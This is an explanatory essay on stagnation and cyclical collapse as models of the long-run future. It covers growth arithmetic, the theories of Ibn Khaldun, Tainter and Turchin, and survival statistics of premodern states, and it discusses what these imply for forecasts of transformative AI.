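# Stagnation and Cyclical Recurrence as Models of the Long-Run Future, and What They Imply for Transformative AI

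## What could the long-run future look like, and where does AI fit in?

The long-run future of humanity is the course that population, technology and prosperity will take over centuries and millennia. One old view is that civilisations rise, decay and fall, and new ones replace them. Another is that growth and invention slow down until each generation lives much as its parents did. A newer, rival expectation is that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world as thoroughly as farming or industry did. Whether either older view gives a reason to doubt this depends on what slows or falls, and how far, so the terms need to be defined, starting with growth.

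### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure an economy by its output, the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Suppose a country of 100 people produces 1,000 units of output, or 10 each. If output grows by 3 percent and the population by 1 percent, then next year 101 people produce 1,030 units, or about 10.2 each, so output per person grows by about 2 percent. Growth compounds, so a quantity that grows at a steady yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2 percent, 23 at 3 percent, and less than three at 30 percent.

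Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods invented elsewhere. The richest and most technically advanced countries have nobody to copy, so growth in their output per person, called frontier growth, is a better gauge of how fast useful knowledge is expanding. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives frontier growth as about 2 percent a year since 1900. World output has grown somewhat faster because of population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

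### Two lists of possible futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) sorted possible futures into four families according to the level of technology that humanity reaches and keeps. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, global civilisation repeatedly falls and is rebuilt, never getting beyond a certain level. In a plateau, technological development stops for good, either near today's level or somewhat above it, but before it fundamentally changes human life. In posthumanity, that fundamental change occurs. A world would count as posthuman if, for example, it had more than a trillion people or an average lifespan of more than 500 years. Reaching this condition doesn't require changing human biology, and the transition may be sudden or gradual. Life at a higher level of technology is also not necessarily better.

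Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, starts from the rate of growth instead. He calls the assumption that the world economy will keep growing by a few percent a year "business as usual", and describes three alternatives. In stagnation, growth fades away. In explosion, growth accelerates until the economy doubles every year, or even every week. In collapse, a global catastrophe sets civilisation back so far that it never regains today's growth, with human extinction as the extreme case.

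The lists overlap without matching, because one concerns levels and the other rates.

| Family in Bostrom | What happens to technology | Nearest outcome in Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | It ends with humanity | Collapse, in its extreme form |
| Recurrent collapse | It rises and falls within a band | Collapse, if growth never regains today's rate; otherwise no exact match |
| Plateau | It stops below the posthuman level | Stagnation |
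| Posthumanity | It passes that level | Explosion, if the ascent is sudden; if it is slow, ordinary growth that ends at a very high level |

The last row matters most for AI, because the claim that growth will end does not imply that nothing transformative will happen. An economy that stops growing after a thousandfold expansion, for example, has stagnated in Karnofsky's sense but may still be posthuman in Bostrom's.

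A future can also move from one row to another. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) use their own four classes, which can overlap: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. A technical breakthrough could end in catastrophe, and the survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild and later go on to a transformation. They think the status quo is the least likely to last.

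### Why business as usual cannot last

Karnofsky supports the same judgement with arithmetic. The idea predates his essay. The economics website Econlib (2009) quoted the economist Robin Hanson as writing that current growth rates could not continue for ten thousand more years.

Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year, which is a cautious choice, since the world as a whole grows faster. It then doubles every 35 years, and 8,200 years contain about 234 doublings. The result is

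1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70,

so the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. For comparison, Karnofsky counts the atoms in the galaxy. The highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the sun, which is itself about 2 × 10^30 kilograms. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Nobody could travel farther than 8,200 light-years in that time, so the whole galaxy is already a generous allowance. Every atom in it would have to support five or six economies the size of today's.

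The astronomical inputs hardly affect the conclusion. Because growth compounds, a thousand times as many atoms would add only about 350 years. Halving the growth rate to 1 percent roughly doubles the time, to about 16,000 years.

A better objection is that people could perhaps go on getting richer without using more matter. A good song, for example, uses no more matter than a bad one. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers by granting absurdly favourable assumptions. He supposes that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, that a person could live a full year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. At 2 percent growth a year, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky puts the number of seconds in a year ten times too high, but correcting this moves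 the date by little more than a century.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times more valuable.

Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this, since some arrangement of matter might conceivably hold that much value. But he argues that a civilisation able to find such an arrangement would probably approach the limit quickly, and that a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect steady 2 percent growth until then. That seems right. He also cites a parallel calculation that avoids the puzzle about value by counting energy instead: if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. But an economy can learn to use energy more efficiently, so the calculation is stronger evidence for a limit on energy use than for a limit on economic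 output.

Growth at today's rate, then, will almost certainly end within ten thousand years, but the arithmetic doesn't show when or how. Growth could start to fade next decade or continue for another three thousand years, and a forecast about AI in this century is compatible with either. An explosion would end growth sooner, since an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years. Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely than a gradual fading, but he bases this on separate evidence, the acceleration of growth over past millennia. Davidson finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Repeated collapse could be an exception to the limit, since an economy that catastrophes kept shrinking could grow by 2 percent a year in between, century after century, without ever getting near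 it.

### Slowing down, stopping and falling

Stagnation means a lasting fall in the rate of growth and innovation towards zero, while society keeps what it has already achieved. It still has power stations and vaccines, for example, but stops inventing better ones. A plateau is a much stronger claim because it is permanent by definition, whereas even a century of stagnation could end in a new burst of invention. Evidence that research is slowing down therefore supports stagnation directly, but it supports a plateau only with much further argument. Bostrom thinks a plateau near or modestly above today's level is unlikely.

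In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the mechanism as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that delay further innovation. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can clear them, growth stagnates. If innovations keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations pull ahead, growth runs away into what some writers call a singularity. They add that technological progress might alternate between fast and slow phases. This would be a mild cycle, because the pace would vary but no earlier gains would be lost.

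Cyclical recurrence is the harsher claim that societies rise and fall repeatedly through causes that their own rise sets in motion. For example, a long peace might let a population outgrow its farmland. A long series of fallen societies would not establish this claim, because epidemics or earthquakes could topple one kingdom after another without any such cycle. Bostrom points out that development can rise steadily within a single turn of a cycle, so people living through the rising phase would see much the same thing as if history had a permanent direction. Two centuries of industrial growth are therefore not enough to settle whether history is cyclical.

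Collapse means a large and lasting loss of a society's political, economic and technical capacities. People use the word for events of very different sizes, and much of the disagreement about cycles comes from switching between these uses.

The smallest of these events is the end of a state, or state termination, which may involve no collapse at all. The Ming dynasty fell in 1644, for example, but China's farming, writing and crafts continued under the Qing. E-International Relations, a website on world politics, reports that archaeologists increasingly treat even the collapses of ancient states as part of a reorganisation that can produce new political units.

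A regional civilisation can collapse while its neighbours survive. Mycenaean Greece lost its palaces and its system of writing after about 1200 BCE, but Egypt and Assyria did not. Bostrom notes that every collapse on record was local and that other advanced societies could continue where the fallen one left off. A global collapse would leave no such societies, so past collapses are weak evidence about the fate of a worldwide civilisation. They might make its prospects look worse than they are, if today's world has more places from which to recover, or better than they are, if its parts now depend on one another so closely that they would fall together.

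Even a global collapse need not be final. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "irreversible civilizational collapse" only for cases in which humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. By their account, humanity can recover without bringing back today's institutions or technologies.

### Three ways to doubt transformative AI

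In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He gave examples of systems that would probably qualify. One could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. Another could do, at a similar cost, the jobs that employed most of the world's full-time workers in 2016. Neither would have to resemble a human mind or outperform people at everything.

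AI would have to change the world enormously to count as transformative. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that readers kept confusing the idea with a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people typically use for something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the original Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

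Other writers define the term differently, and the choice of definition affects what stagnation could show. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it by ability, as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Under that definition, transformative AI could exist and change little if people did not use it. Davidson reports that Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Under that definition, a stagnating economy could not contain transformative AI, however capable its machines were. Karnofsky's definition suits a comparison of long-run futures best, because it is based on historical effect and does not specify a growth rate.

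A model of the long-run future could cast doubt on forecasts of transformative AI in three ways. It could suggest that AI of the required ability might come later than forecasters expect, have smaller effects than they expect, or never come.

Delay is the easiest outcome to argue for. A war that destroyed chip factories would postpone advanced AI, and so would a long decline in research. A fifty-year delay matters a great deal to a government planning for 2050, but it makes almost no difference to where humanity stands in the year 5000.

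A claim that AI will have smaller effects needs a different kind of evidence, about what happens once capable machines exist. Such machines might do most office work while energy shortages or slow physical experiments limit total output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes economic models whose results range from modest gains to explosive growth, depending partly on how well machines can substitute for people and on how new ideas arise. If AI raised annual growth from 2 to 3 percent for ten years, output would be about 10 percent higher than without it. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

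The claim that transformative AI will never arrive needs the most proof, because it requires a lasting obstacle. Bostrom asks people who doubt that some technology will arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale, and whether they would still say no if given 200 years, or 10,000. Public arguments about AI often leave this unclear. Among the sceptics whom Fisher and Severini discuss, the philosopher John Searle represents the view that intelligence may be possible only in living things, which would rule out genuine machine intelligence at any date. The economist Daron Acemoglu also counts as a sceptic, but he forecast modest effects and deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, so his forecast could be entirely correct even if transformative AI arrived a year later.

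### Rivals that can both be partly true

Stagnation and cyclical recurrence both contradict business as usual, but they differ in what happens to past gains. In a stagnating world the gains remain, so a later generation can resume from the highest point anyone has reached, while in a cyclical world at least some are lost and have to be won back. Bostrom's abstract explanation for why the two ideas tend to appear together is that a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually either settle into one state or return to earlier ones. He does not think human history has run long enough for this to apply. Still, anyone who rules out endless novelty is left with roughly these two options.

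The stagnation and recurrence models can both hold, but only at different scales or in different periods, because one civilisation cannot keep its achievements and lose them at the same time. States might rise and fall every few centuries while the world's stock of technology grows or stalls. A stagnant economy might also become more vulnerable to collapse if groups that once shared in growth began to fight over a fixed total. Bostrom allows that a plateau could follow one or more rounds of collapse and recovery.

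AI could shape these futures as well as being an alternative to them. It could end a period of stagnation by doing research that people had found too costly. It could also cause civilisation to collapse, the danger that Sienicki and Sienicki analyse. Such a collapse would happen because AI had arrived and had very large effects, so it would not be evidence that transformative AI will be delayed, have small effects or never arrive.

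## Why would civilisations rise and fall in cycles?

A cyclical theory has to explain how a society's success eventually weakens it, and ideally also why another society rises afterwards. Several of the theories below assume that most people farm and that the population is close to the limit of what the land can feed. This was normal before industrialisation but is no longer true of rich economies, so a theory that depends on it may be a poor guide to the future even if it is right about the past.

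### Ibn Khaldun and the loss of solidarity

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406), a scholar from Tunis who advised several North African rulers, completed the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his history of the world, in 1377. Its central idea is *asabiyya*, the solidarity that makes members of a group fight for one another and share what they win. He argued that it is strongest among nomads at the edges of states, because they depend on one another to survive.

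A group with strong asabiyya, or solidarity, conquers a rich state whose rulers have lost theirs. Ibn Khaldun's *Empires have Their Natural Term* describes how the conquerors' own generation stays tough and united, but their children have power and money and take up settled life. Comfort and rivalry then split the ruling house into factions, until a new group from the frontier overthrows it. Ibn Khaldun thought that dynasties seldom last more than three generations, or about 120 years. Victory leads to the later fall because it brings wealth and safety, which make solidarity unnecessary.

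He also had an economic explanation, summarised in *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics* (Wittmann and Kuehn, 2024). A young state spends little and taxes lightly, so its population grows. As the state prospers, it spends more on comforts, officials and defence. Once the population reaches its limit, the rulers can maintain their income only by taxing each person more heavily, which may ruin the economy and cause famine or revolt.

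This economic explanation depends on a limit to population. The argument from solidarity instead depends on poor outsiders being able to defeat a rich state, and industrial wealth buys weapons that no tribal cavalry can match. Comfort might still weaken a modern ruling class, but the theory would then have to explain where its successors come from. The theory also explains only how states end, because the conquerors take over working cities and farms.

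### Dynasties and life cycles

Traditional Chinese historians described a similar cycle in moral terms. A virtuous founder receives the Mandate of Heaven, the divine approval that entitles him to rule. Peace brings prosperity and a larger population, but the court grows corrupt and mishandles a flood or drought that an honest government could have managed, which leads to famine and rebellion. The victor of the civil war claims the Mandate, and the cycle begins again. Population growth and neglected public works could plausibly explain how the rise leads to the fall, and both matter most in a farming society. The moral explanation is weaker because it doesn't show why later rulers should be worse than earlier ones.

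Other writers compared whole civilisations with living things. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* (Raulo, Rojas et al., 2023) traces the comparison back to Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BCE. Oswald Spengler made it the basis of *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922), in which each culture passes through childhood, youth, maturity and old age. He called the last, rigid phase "civilisation" and thought the West had reached it. Arnold Toynbee (*A Study of History*, 1934–1961) criticised Spengler and put more weight on choice. In his account, a civilisation grows while a creative minority finds answers to new challenges and others willingly imitate that minority. The civilisation breaks down when the minority loses its creativity and rules by force, typically through a large empire.

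The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, objected that the comparison with organisms leaves out the cause. Biologists can study the processes that make animals age, such as those governed by genes, but nobody has identified an equivalent in societies. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had answered earlier critics of the comparison in 1958 by saying that "growth" was only a metaphor. That defence is fair, but a metaphor cannot explain why a society dies. Toynbee comes closer to a mechanism, since past success might make leaders complacent, but he gave no way to measure creativity apart from the success it was supposed to explain. Tainter also complained that such writers relied on their own tastes. Toynbee, for example, disapproved of empires, while Kroeber counted Egypt's expansion as a success. Spengler's life stages and Toynbee's creative minorities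 don't require a shortage of food, but without a testable cause they give little reason to expect an industrial civilisation to follow the same course.

### Tainter and the rising cost of complexity

Tainter's own theory assumes that societies are organisations for solving problems, that they need energy to keep running, that greater complexity takes more resources per person, and that investing resources in complexity often reaches a point of falling marginal returns. A society is more complex when it has more specialised jobs, ranks and institutions, with more information passing between them. The marginal return is the benefit from the last unit of resources invested, which can be small even when the average benefit is still high.

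Returns fall because people use the easiest solutions first. They farm the best land before the hillsides, and they make broadly useful discoveries before narrow and expensive ones. A society cannot stop at the best point, because new problems keep arising and solving them often only preserves what it already has.

A hypothetical kingdom's farms produce 40 units of grain a year beyond what its people need. From time to time the kingdom faces a new problem, such as raiders or silted canals, that would destroy 12 units a year if ignored. It solves each one, but every solution uses grain each year, and more of it than the last solution did.

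| Problems solved | Yearly cost of the newest solution | Loss prevented per unit spent on it | Yearly surplus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 34 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 | 10 |

Each decision is sensible on its own, because each solution uses fewer units than the damage it prevents would destroy, but together the decisions make the kingdom fragile. If a drought destroys 25 units, the kingdom can cover the loss after three solutions, when its surplus is 28, but not after four, when its surplus is only 20.

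Tainter argues that falling returns make a society vulnerable in two ways. The first is that it loses its reserves, which makes collapse likely given enough time. If a society can survive anything short of a once-in-200-years disaster, it has about a 39 percent chance of being hit by one within a century. If its reserves shrink until a once-in-50-years disaster would destroy it, the chance rises to 87 percent.

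The second is the loss of support. In the example, solving a sixth problem would cost 12 units and save 12, so a province that paid its share would gain nothing. Peasants and nobles may then resist taxes, break away or decline to defend the state, because collapse can save them resources. Tainter defines collapse as a substantial loss of political and social complexity within a few decades at most, which need not destroy technical knowledge or make most people worse off.

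Rome is his leading example. The accumulated wealth it seized around the Mediterranean covered the cost of its early conquests, but when the conquests ended, it still had to pay for garrisons and officials. Rome survived heavy defeats by Hannibal in the third century BCE, yet the defeat at Adrianople in 378 CE weakened it badly, even though that loss was smaller relative to Rome's size and wealth. Heavy taxes damaged the farms that paid them, and some subjects came to prefer the invaders. The Germanic kingdoms that followed dealt with similar threats at lower cost.

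Tainter argues that falling returns lead to collapse only where there is a power vacuum, because otherwise a strong neighbour would absorb the failing state. The eastern Roman Empire, for example, lost territory to its rivals instead of falling apart. Competing states of roughly equal strength can't safely simplify, so they keep spending and collapse together unless an outside power steps in. He believes this happened to the Maya cities. On this account, in a world full of competing states, a single country is less likely to collapse alone, but a general collapse is still possible.

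A new source of energy can also reverse the decline for a time, or at least offset it. If the kingdom in the example doubled its original surplus to 80 units, it would still have 50 left after solving five problems. The Niskanen Center's *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter* points out that premodern states had few ways to get more energy apart from conquest, and that slow transport limited how far they could conquer.

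Tainter's mechanism therefore requires only that costs rise faster than the means of paying them, so it isn't limited to farming economies near their food limit. He applied it to industrial societies, citing rising costs in research, medicine and administration, and again treated ancient and modern societies together in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (Tainter, 2014). But an industrial society can look for new energy sources and cheaper methods through research, without waiting for a conquest. Whether the theory applies to industrial societies therefore depends on whether research can keep ahead of rising costs, which Tainter's historical cases cannot settle. He acknowledges that economics has no clear answer on whether returns must always fall. His theory also doesn't predict when a civilisation will fall, and it explains the fall much better than the next rise.

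### Goldstone, Turchin and the structural-demographic theory

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed a more exact theory by studying how early modern states broke down in England, France, Turkey and China. Peter Turchin, who helped found cliodynamics, the mathematical study of historical change, later expressed Goldstone's theory in equations. Their structural-demographic theory describes how three parts of society change over time: ordinary people, elites and the state.

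The sequence begins when peace and good harvests let the population grow until there are more workers than the land can usefully employ. Wages fall while rents and food prices rise, so most people become poorer but landowners and employers become richer. Their gains let more families join the elite, which eventually has more members than the available offices and incomes can support. Peter Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The *Research Framework* on his website uses the term "counter-elites" for people who become radical after failing to win the position they wanted. They can lead the discontented poor. Meanwhile, the state runs short of money because rising prices reduce the real value of taxes and a larger population needs a larger army and administration.

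Rebellion becomes likely when these pressures coincide. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares the process to an earthquake, in which pressure builds slowly and fairly predictably but the event that releases it is hard to foresee. Civil war then reduces the population and the size of the elite, which relieves the pressure and allows another expansion.

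A full cycle, called a secular cycle, lasts two to three centuries. Turchin and Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* divides it into expansion, stagflation (continued but slower population growth), crisis and depression. Population growth leads to crisis by making labour cheap and elite positions scarce. The crisis then makes labour scarce again, which allows recovery.

### The demographic-fiscal model

Turchin's demographic-fiscal model, published in 2003, leaves out the elites and describes only population and state finances. Wittmann and Kuehn write it as two linked equations:

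d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*k*(*S*))

d*S*/d*t* = *ρ*₀*N*(1 − *N*/*k*(*S*)) − *βN*

with

*k*(*S*) = *k*₀ + *cS*/(*s*₀ + *S*).

*N* is the population and *S* is the state's stored resources, counted in grain, which cannot fall below zero. The left-hand sides are their rates of change over time, *t*. The other symbols are:

- *k*(*S*), the carrying capacity, is the largest population that the land can support when the state has resources *S*.
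- *r* is the population's growth rate when land is plentiful.
- *ρ*₀ is the tax revenue per person when land is plentiful.
- *β* is the state's yearly spending per person.
- *k*₀ is the carrying capacity without a state.
- *c* is the most that a strong state can add to the carrying capacity, for example by keeping the peace and building canals.
- *s*₀ is the amount of stored resources that produces half of that addition.

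The expression 1 − *N*/*k*(*S*), which appears in both equations, represents the food surplus per person. It falls to zero as the population approaches the carrying capacity. Births and taxes both depend on this surplus, but state spending rises with the population whether or not people produce a surplus. Revenue therefore covers spending only while *N*/*k*(*S*) is below 1 − *β*/*ρ*₀.

Wittmann and Kuehn give sample values: *r* = 0.02, *ρ*₀ = 1, *β* = 0.25, *k*₀ = 1, *c* = 3 and *s*₀ = 10, with a starting population of 0.5 and an empty treasury. The state then breaks even when the population reaches 75 percent of the carrying capacity. If time runs in years, solving the equations numerically gives the following course:

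1. In the first year, revenue is 0.25 and spending is 0.125, so the treasury grows. A richer state raises the carrying capacity, which makes room for more taxpayers.
2. After about 160 years, the population is about 2.6 and the carrying capacity about 3.5. Revenue now only equals spending, and the treasury peaks at about 49.
3. The population keeps growing, because people still produce some surplus food. Tax revenue per person falls below spending per person, and the state starts using up its reserves.
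4. As the reserves shrink, so does the carrying capacity, which cuts revenue further. The treasury takes about 70 years to lose its first half and only about 20 to lose the rest.
5. Just before year 250, the treasury is empty. The land can now support a population of 1, but about 3 live on it, and their numbers fall.

The rise causes the fall, because the population that enriches the state in step 1 bankrupts it in step 3. But the model doesn't produce the next rise. The population settles at 1, where people have no surplus to tax, and a new state can form only if an outside event cuts the population below 0.75 or gives somebody a stock of resources. The cycle is about as long as a secular cycle, but that isn't evidence for the theory, because the length depends on the values chosen for the model.

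Turchin and Korotayev (2006), in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*, closed the loop by adding a third variable, the intensity of civil war, *W*:

d*W*/d*t* = *aN*² − *bW* − *αS*.

In the first term, conflict grows with crowding because groups meet and clash more often. In the second, it fades as people tire of it, and in the third, a well-funded state suppresses it. The constants *a*, *b* and *α* set the strength of each effect. War kills people and lowers the carrying capacity, because frightened farmers abandon exposed fields. When the state runs out of money, war reduces the population until revenue exceeds spending again, and a new cycle begins without an outside cause.

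These equations show that the proposed causes could produce cycles, but other assumptions give different results. In the two-equation model, for example, higher taxes help both the state and the population for a while, contrary to Ibn Khaldun's warning about heavy taxation. Wittmann and Kuehn built an alternative model in which a wealthy state can harm its people. In that model, regular cycles appear only when certain values pass a threshold.

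### Does the theory apply to industrial states?

The demographic-fiscal model depends on a farming economy being near its food limit. Suppose technology raised the carrying capacity by a steady *g* percent a year, regardless of the state's finances. If *g* were lower than the population's maximum growth rate, *r*, the population would settle at a share 1 − *g*/*r* of the carrying capacity. With the sample values, the state would stay solvent as long as *g* exceeded 0.5 percent. Output in industrial economies has grown several times faster than that. A modern state can still go bankrupt, especially since governments tend to spend more per person as countries grow richer, but it would do so because of its budget rather than a shortage of land. Turchin and Korotayev present their own version as a model of agrarian states, and *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez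 and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) likewise defines secular cycles as swings in pre-industrial farming societies.

Turchin nevertheless applies the wider structural-demographic theory to modern states. He reasons that every large state has workers, elites and a government with bills to pay, so the same pressures can arise without hunger. In 2020, Turchin and Korotayev argued that researchers must adapt the theory to each country. For the United States, they replaced food with the relative wage, which is a typical worker's wage divided by output per person. The relative wage can fall while workers are becoming richer, if output per person grows faster than their pay.

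A fall in workers' relative wage can eventually leave elites worse off and increase competition among them, even without a shortage of food. Suppose that wages take 60 percent of output and that the elite, 1 percent of the population, divides the other 40 percent equally. Each member of the elite then receives 40 times the average output per person. If the wage share falls to 50 percent, each receives 50 times the average. The windfall attracts newcomers, and if the elite doubles to 2 percent of the population, each member receives only 25 times the average. The original members are now worse off than before wages fell, and they have more rivals for the same offices.

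Turchin and Korotayev combine the pressures in a Political Stress Indicator, which multiplies three quantities:

- **Mass mobilisation potential** rises when relative wages fall, when more people live in cities and when more of them are in their twenties.
- **Elite mobilisation potential** rises when elites become more numerous, when their relative incomes fall and when government posts become scarcer.
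- **State fiscal distress** is public debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Because the three factors multiply, raising each by 25 percent nearly doubles their product, while a very low value of one can offset high values of the others. Modernisation can even add to the pressure. When a country first escapes the food limit, its population may grow so fast that 20 to 25 years later an unusually large number of young adults are looking for work.

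These are good reasons to think that the theory could explain unrest in a modern state, though *The structural-demographic theory revisited* disputes its predictions using American data for 1948–2020. They are weaker reasons to expect a modern secular cycle. In a farming society, hunger and war reduce the number of workers, which raises wages and starts the recovery. The modern version of the theory has no equally dependable mechanism for recovery, so what follows a crisis depends more on politics. Pressure also doesn't have to end in breakdown. Peter Turchin's website describes a 2025 study of societies that defused such crises through reform, including early republican Rome and nineteenth-century England.

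The indicator also contains no measure of technology. A country with a high score might have riots, a revolution or a civil war, any of which could interrupt research and delay advanced AI. To imply a lasting obstacle, the theory would have to show that such crises destroy technical knowledge faster than people can recover it, or prevent them from ever using it.

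## Does the historical record show cycles?

Hundreds of states have risen and fallen in the past 5,000 years. This history shows a cycle only if states fell at fairly regular intervals, or if a state's risk of falling grew as it aged or as some measurable pressure built up inside it.

### What a cycle would look like in the data

The most useful measure is the hazard rate, the chance that something that still exists will end within the next year. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, borrows three patterns from biology. Humans rarely die young, but their risk climbs steeply in old age. Most clams die almost immediately, but the few survivors are much safer. House sparrows face the same risk at every age. A state that resembled a human would be wearing out from within, as the cyclical theories claim, whereas one that resembled a sparrow would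 end by chance, whatever its age.

Chance alone can produce an eventful history. Suppose every state has a 1 in 300 chance of ending each year, whatever its age, and a new state immediately replaces each one that falls. The average state would last 300 years, so about ten would rise and fall in a single territory over 3,000 years. One in ten would last less than 32 years, and one in ten more than 690. A state that had survived five centuries would have a 72 percent chance of surviving the next one, the same as a new state. Historians could write a plausible story of decline for each fall, even though the risk of collapse had never increased.

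In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood and two colleagues examined the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that they ended at a constant rate. Although the emperors aged, the chance that a reign would end in a given year did not measurably increase the longer it had lasted. Half of the reigns were over within ten years.

If states followed a strict cycle, lasting 300 years give or take 30, the standard deviation of their lifespans (how widely they spread around the average) would be a tenth of the average. If the risk of collapse were constant, the two would be equal. Few modern theorists expect strictly regular cycles, though. Turchin and Korotayev write that their oscillations have no fixed period, and that counting the years since the last outbreak of violence is a bad way to forecast the next. Irregular lifespans don't refute their theory, but a risk of collapse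 that stayed the same as states aged would be harder to reconcile with it, because accumulating pressure should make older states more fragile.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates that Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s. The lifespans averaged about 220 years and fitted a constant risk of ending, regardless of an empire's age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five millennia. Their lifespans had an average of 298 years and a standard deviation of 310, and a constant risk implies that these two figures should be about equal. Ciliberti found no significant departure from the constant-risk curve in a formal test, but adds that such a result cannot prove the curve correct.

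Harper reached the same conclusion from 87 agrarian civilisations, with a risk of 0.35 percent a year. (Harper gives their half-life as 82 years, but that rate implies about 198.) However, Harper's fitted curve starts at 107 civilisations and takes 58 years to fall to 87, so the real civilisations must have disappeared more slowly at first than the curve implies. This could be an accident of a rough fit, but it would also happen if young civilisations were less likely to disappear than old ones.

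Anders Sandberg examined whether societies age or collapse through bad luck in a 2023 chapter, *The Lifespan of Civilizations*. According to Harper, Sandberg found that civilisations do not themselves age, but they can make their surroundings more dangerous, so the risk may still rise over time. *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* reports that Sandberg extended Arbesman's analysis to other datasets in a draft book and got the same result.

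The main evidence on the other side comes from *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study deaths, to 324 premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding, then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the team found a similar pattern in a second database, Seshat, with 291 entries. The two datasets overlap, so this is not a full replication.

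Scheffer and colleagues describe a milder kind of ageing in states than in people. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* points out that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100. A state's risk of collapse rises for its first two centuries and then levels off, so some states can last for a very long time. The period of rising risk is about as long as a short secular cycle, which is the best statistical support for the cyclical theories, but the levelling-off means that an old state doesn't have to fall by any particular date.

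Chi Xu, one of the researchers, told the university that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years. This might look like an exception, but chance could also explain it. If dynasties lasted 100 years on average and faced a constant risk of ending, each would have a 5 percent chance of passing 300 years, and in about a third of cases none of 22 dynasties would.

### Why the studies disagree

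Part of the disagreement probably comes from sample sizes. The table compares a constant yearly risk of 0.35 percent with an invented alternative in which the risk rises evenly from 0.2 percent at founding to 0.5 percent at age 200, then stays there.

| Age in years | Still standing, constant risk | Still standing, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 76% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 18% |
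| 600 | 12% | 7% |

With 41 empires, the predicted numbers of survivors at age 100 with and without ageing differ by only about two. Chance variation is typically larger than that, so Arbesman could hardly have detected ageing of this size. In Ciliberti's sample, the difference is nine survivors and chance variation is six. With 324 states, the difference is about 18 and chance variation is typically about eight. A finding of "no ageing" in the smaller samples is therefore compatible with moderate ageing.

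Whether states appear to become more fragile with age can also depend on which cases are included and how they are divided. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire that lasted more than a millennium, and lists Elam in Iran, at about 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice among the five longest-lived. MOROS (Mortality of States), the dataset behind the ageing result, leaves out Elam and Venice and allows Rome's change from republic to empire to count as the end of a state. Leaving out very long-lived states, or dividing them into shorter ones, makes old age look more dangerous.

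Omitting short-lived states would have a similar effect. If 1,000 states faced a constant risk of ending of 0.35 percent a year, about 160 would end within 50 years. If historians had no record of half of those, only 80 of the 920 known states, or 9 percent, would have ended that early. Of the states that survived, 16 percent would end in the next 50 years, so states would seem to become more fragile with age. MOROS may omit some short-lived states by design. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could work without a ruler's charisma, which tends to exclude kingdoms that died with their founder. Such gaps could explain a low risk in the first few decades more easily than a rise that continues for two centuries.

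### What counts as the end of a state?

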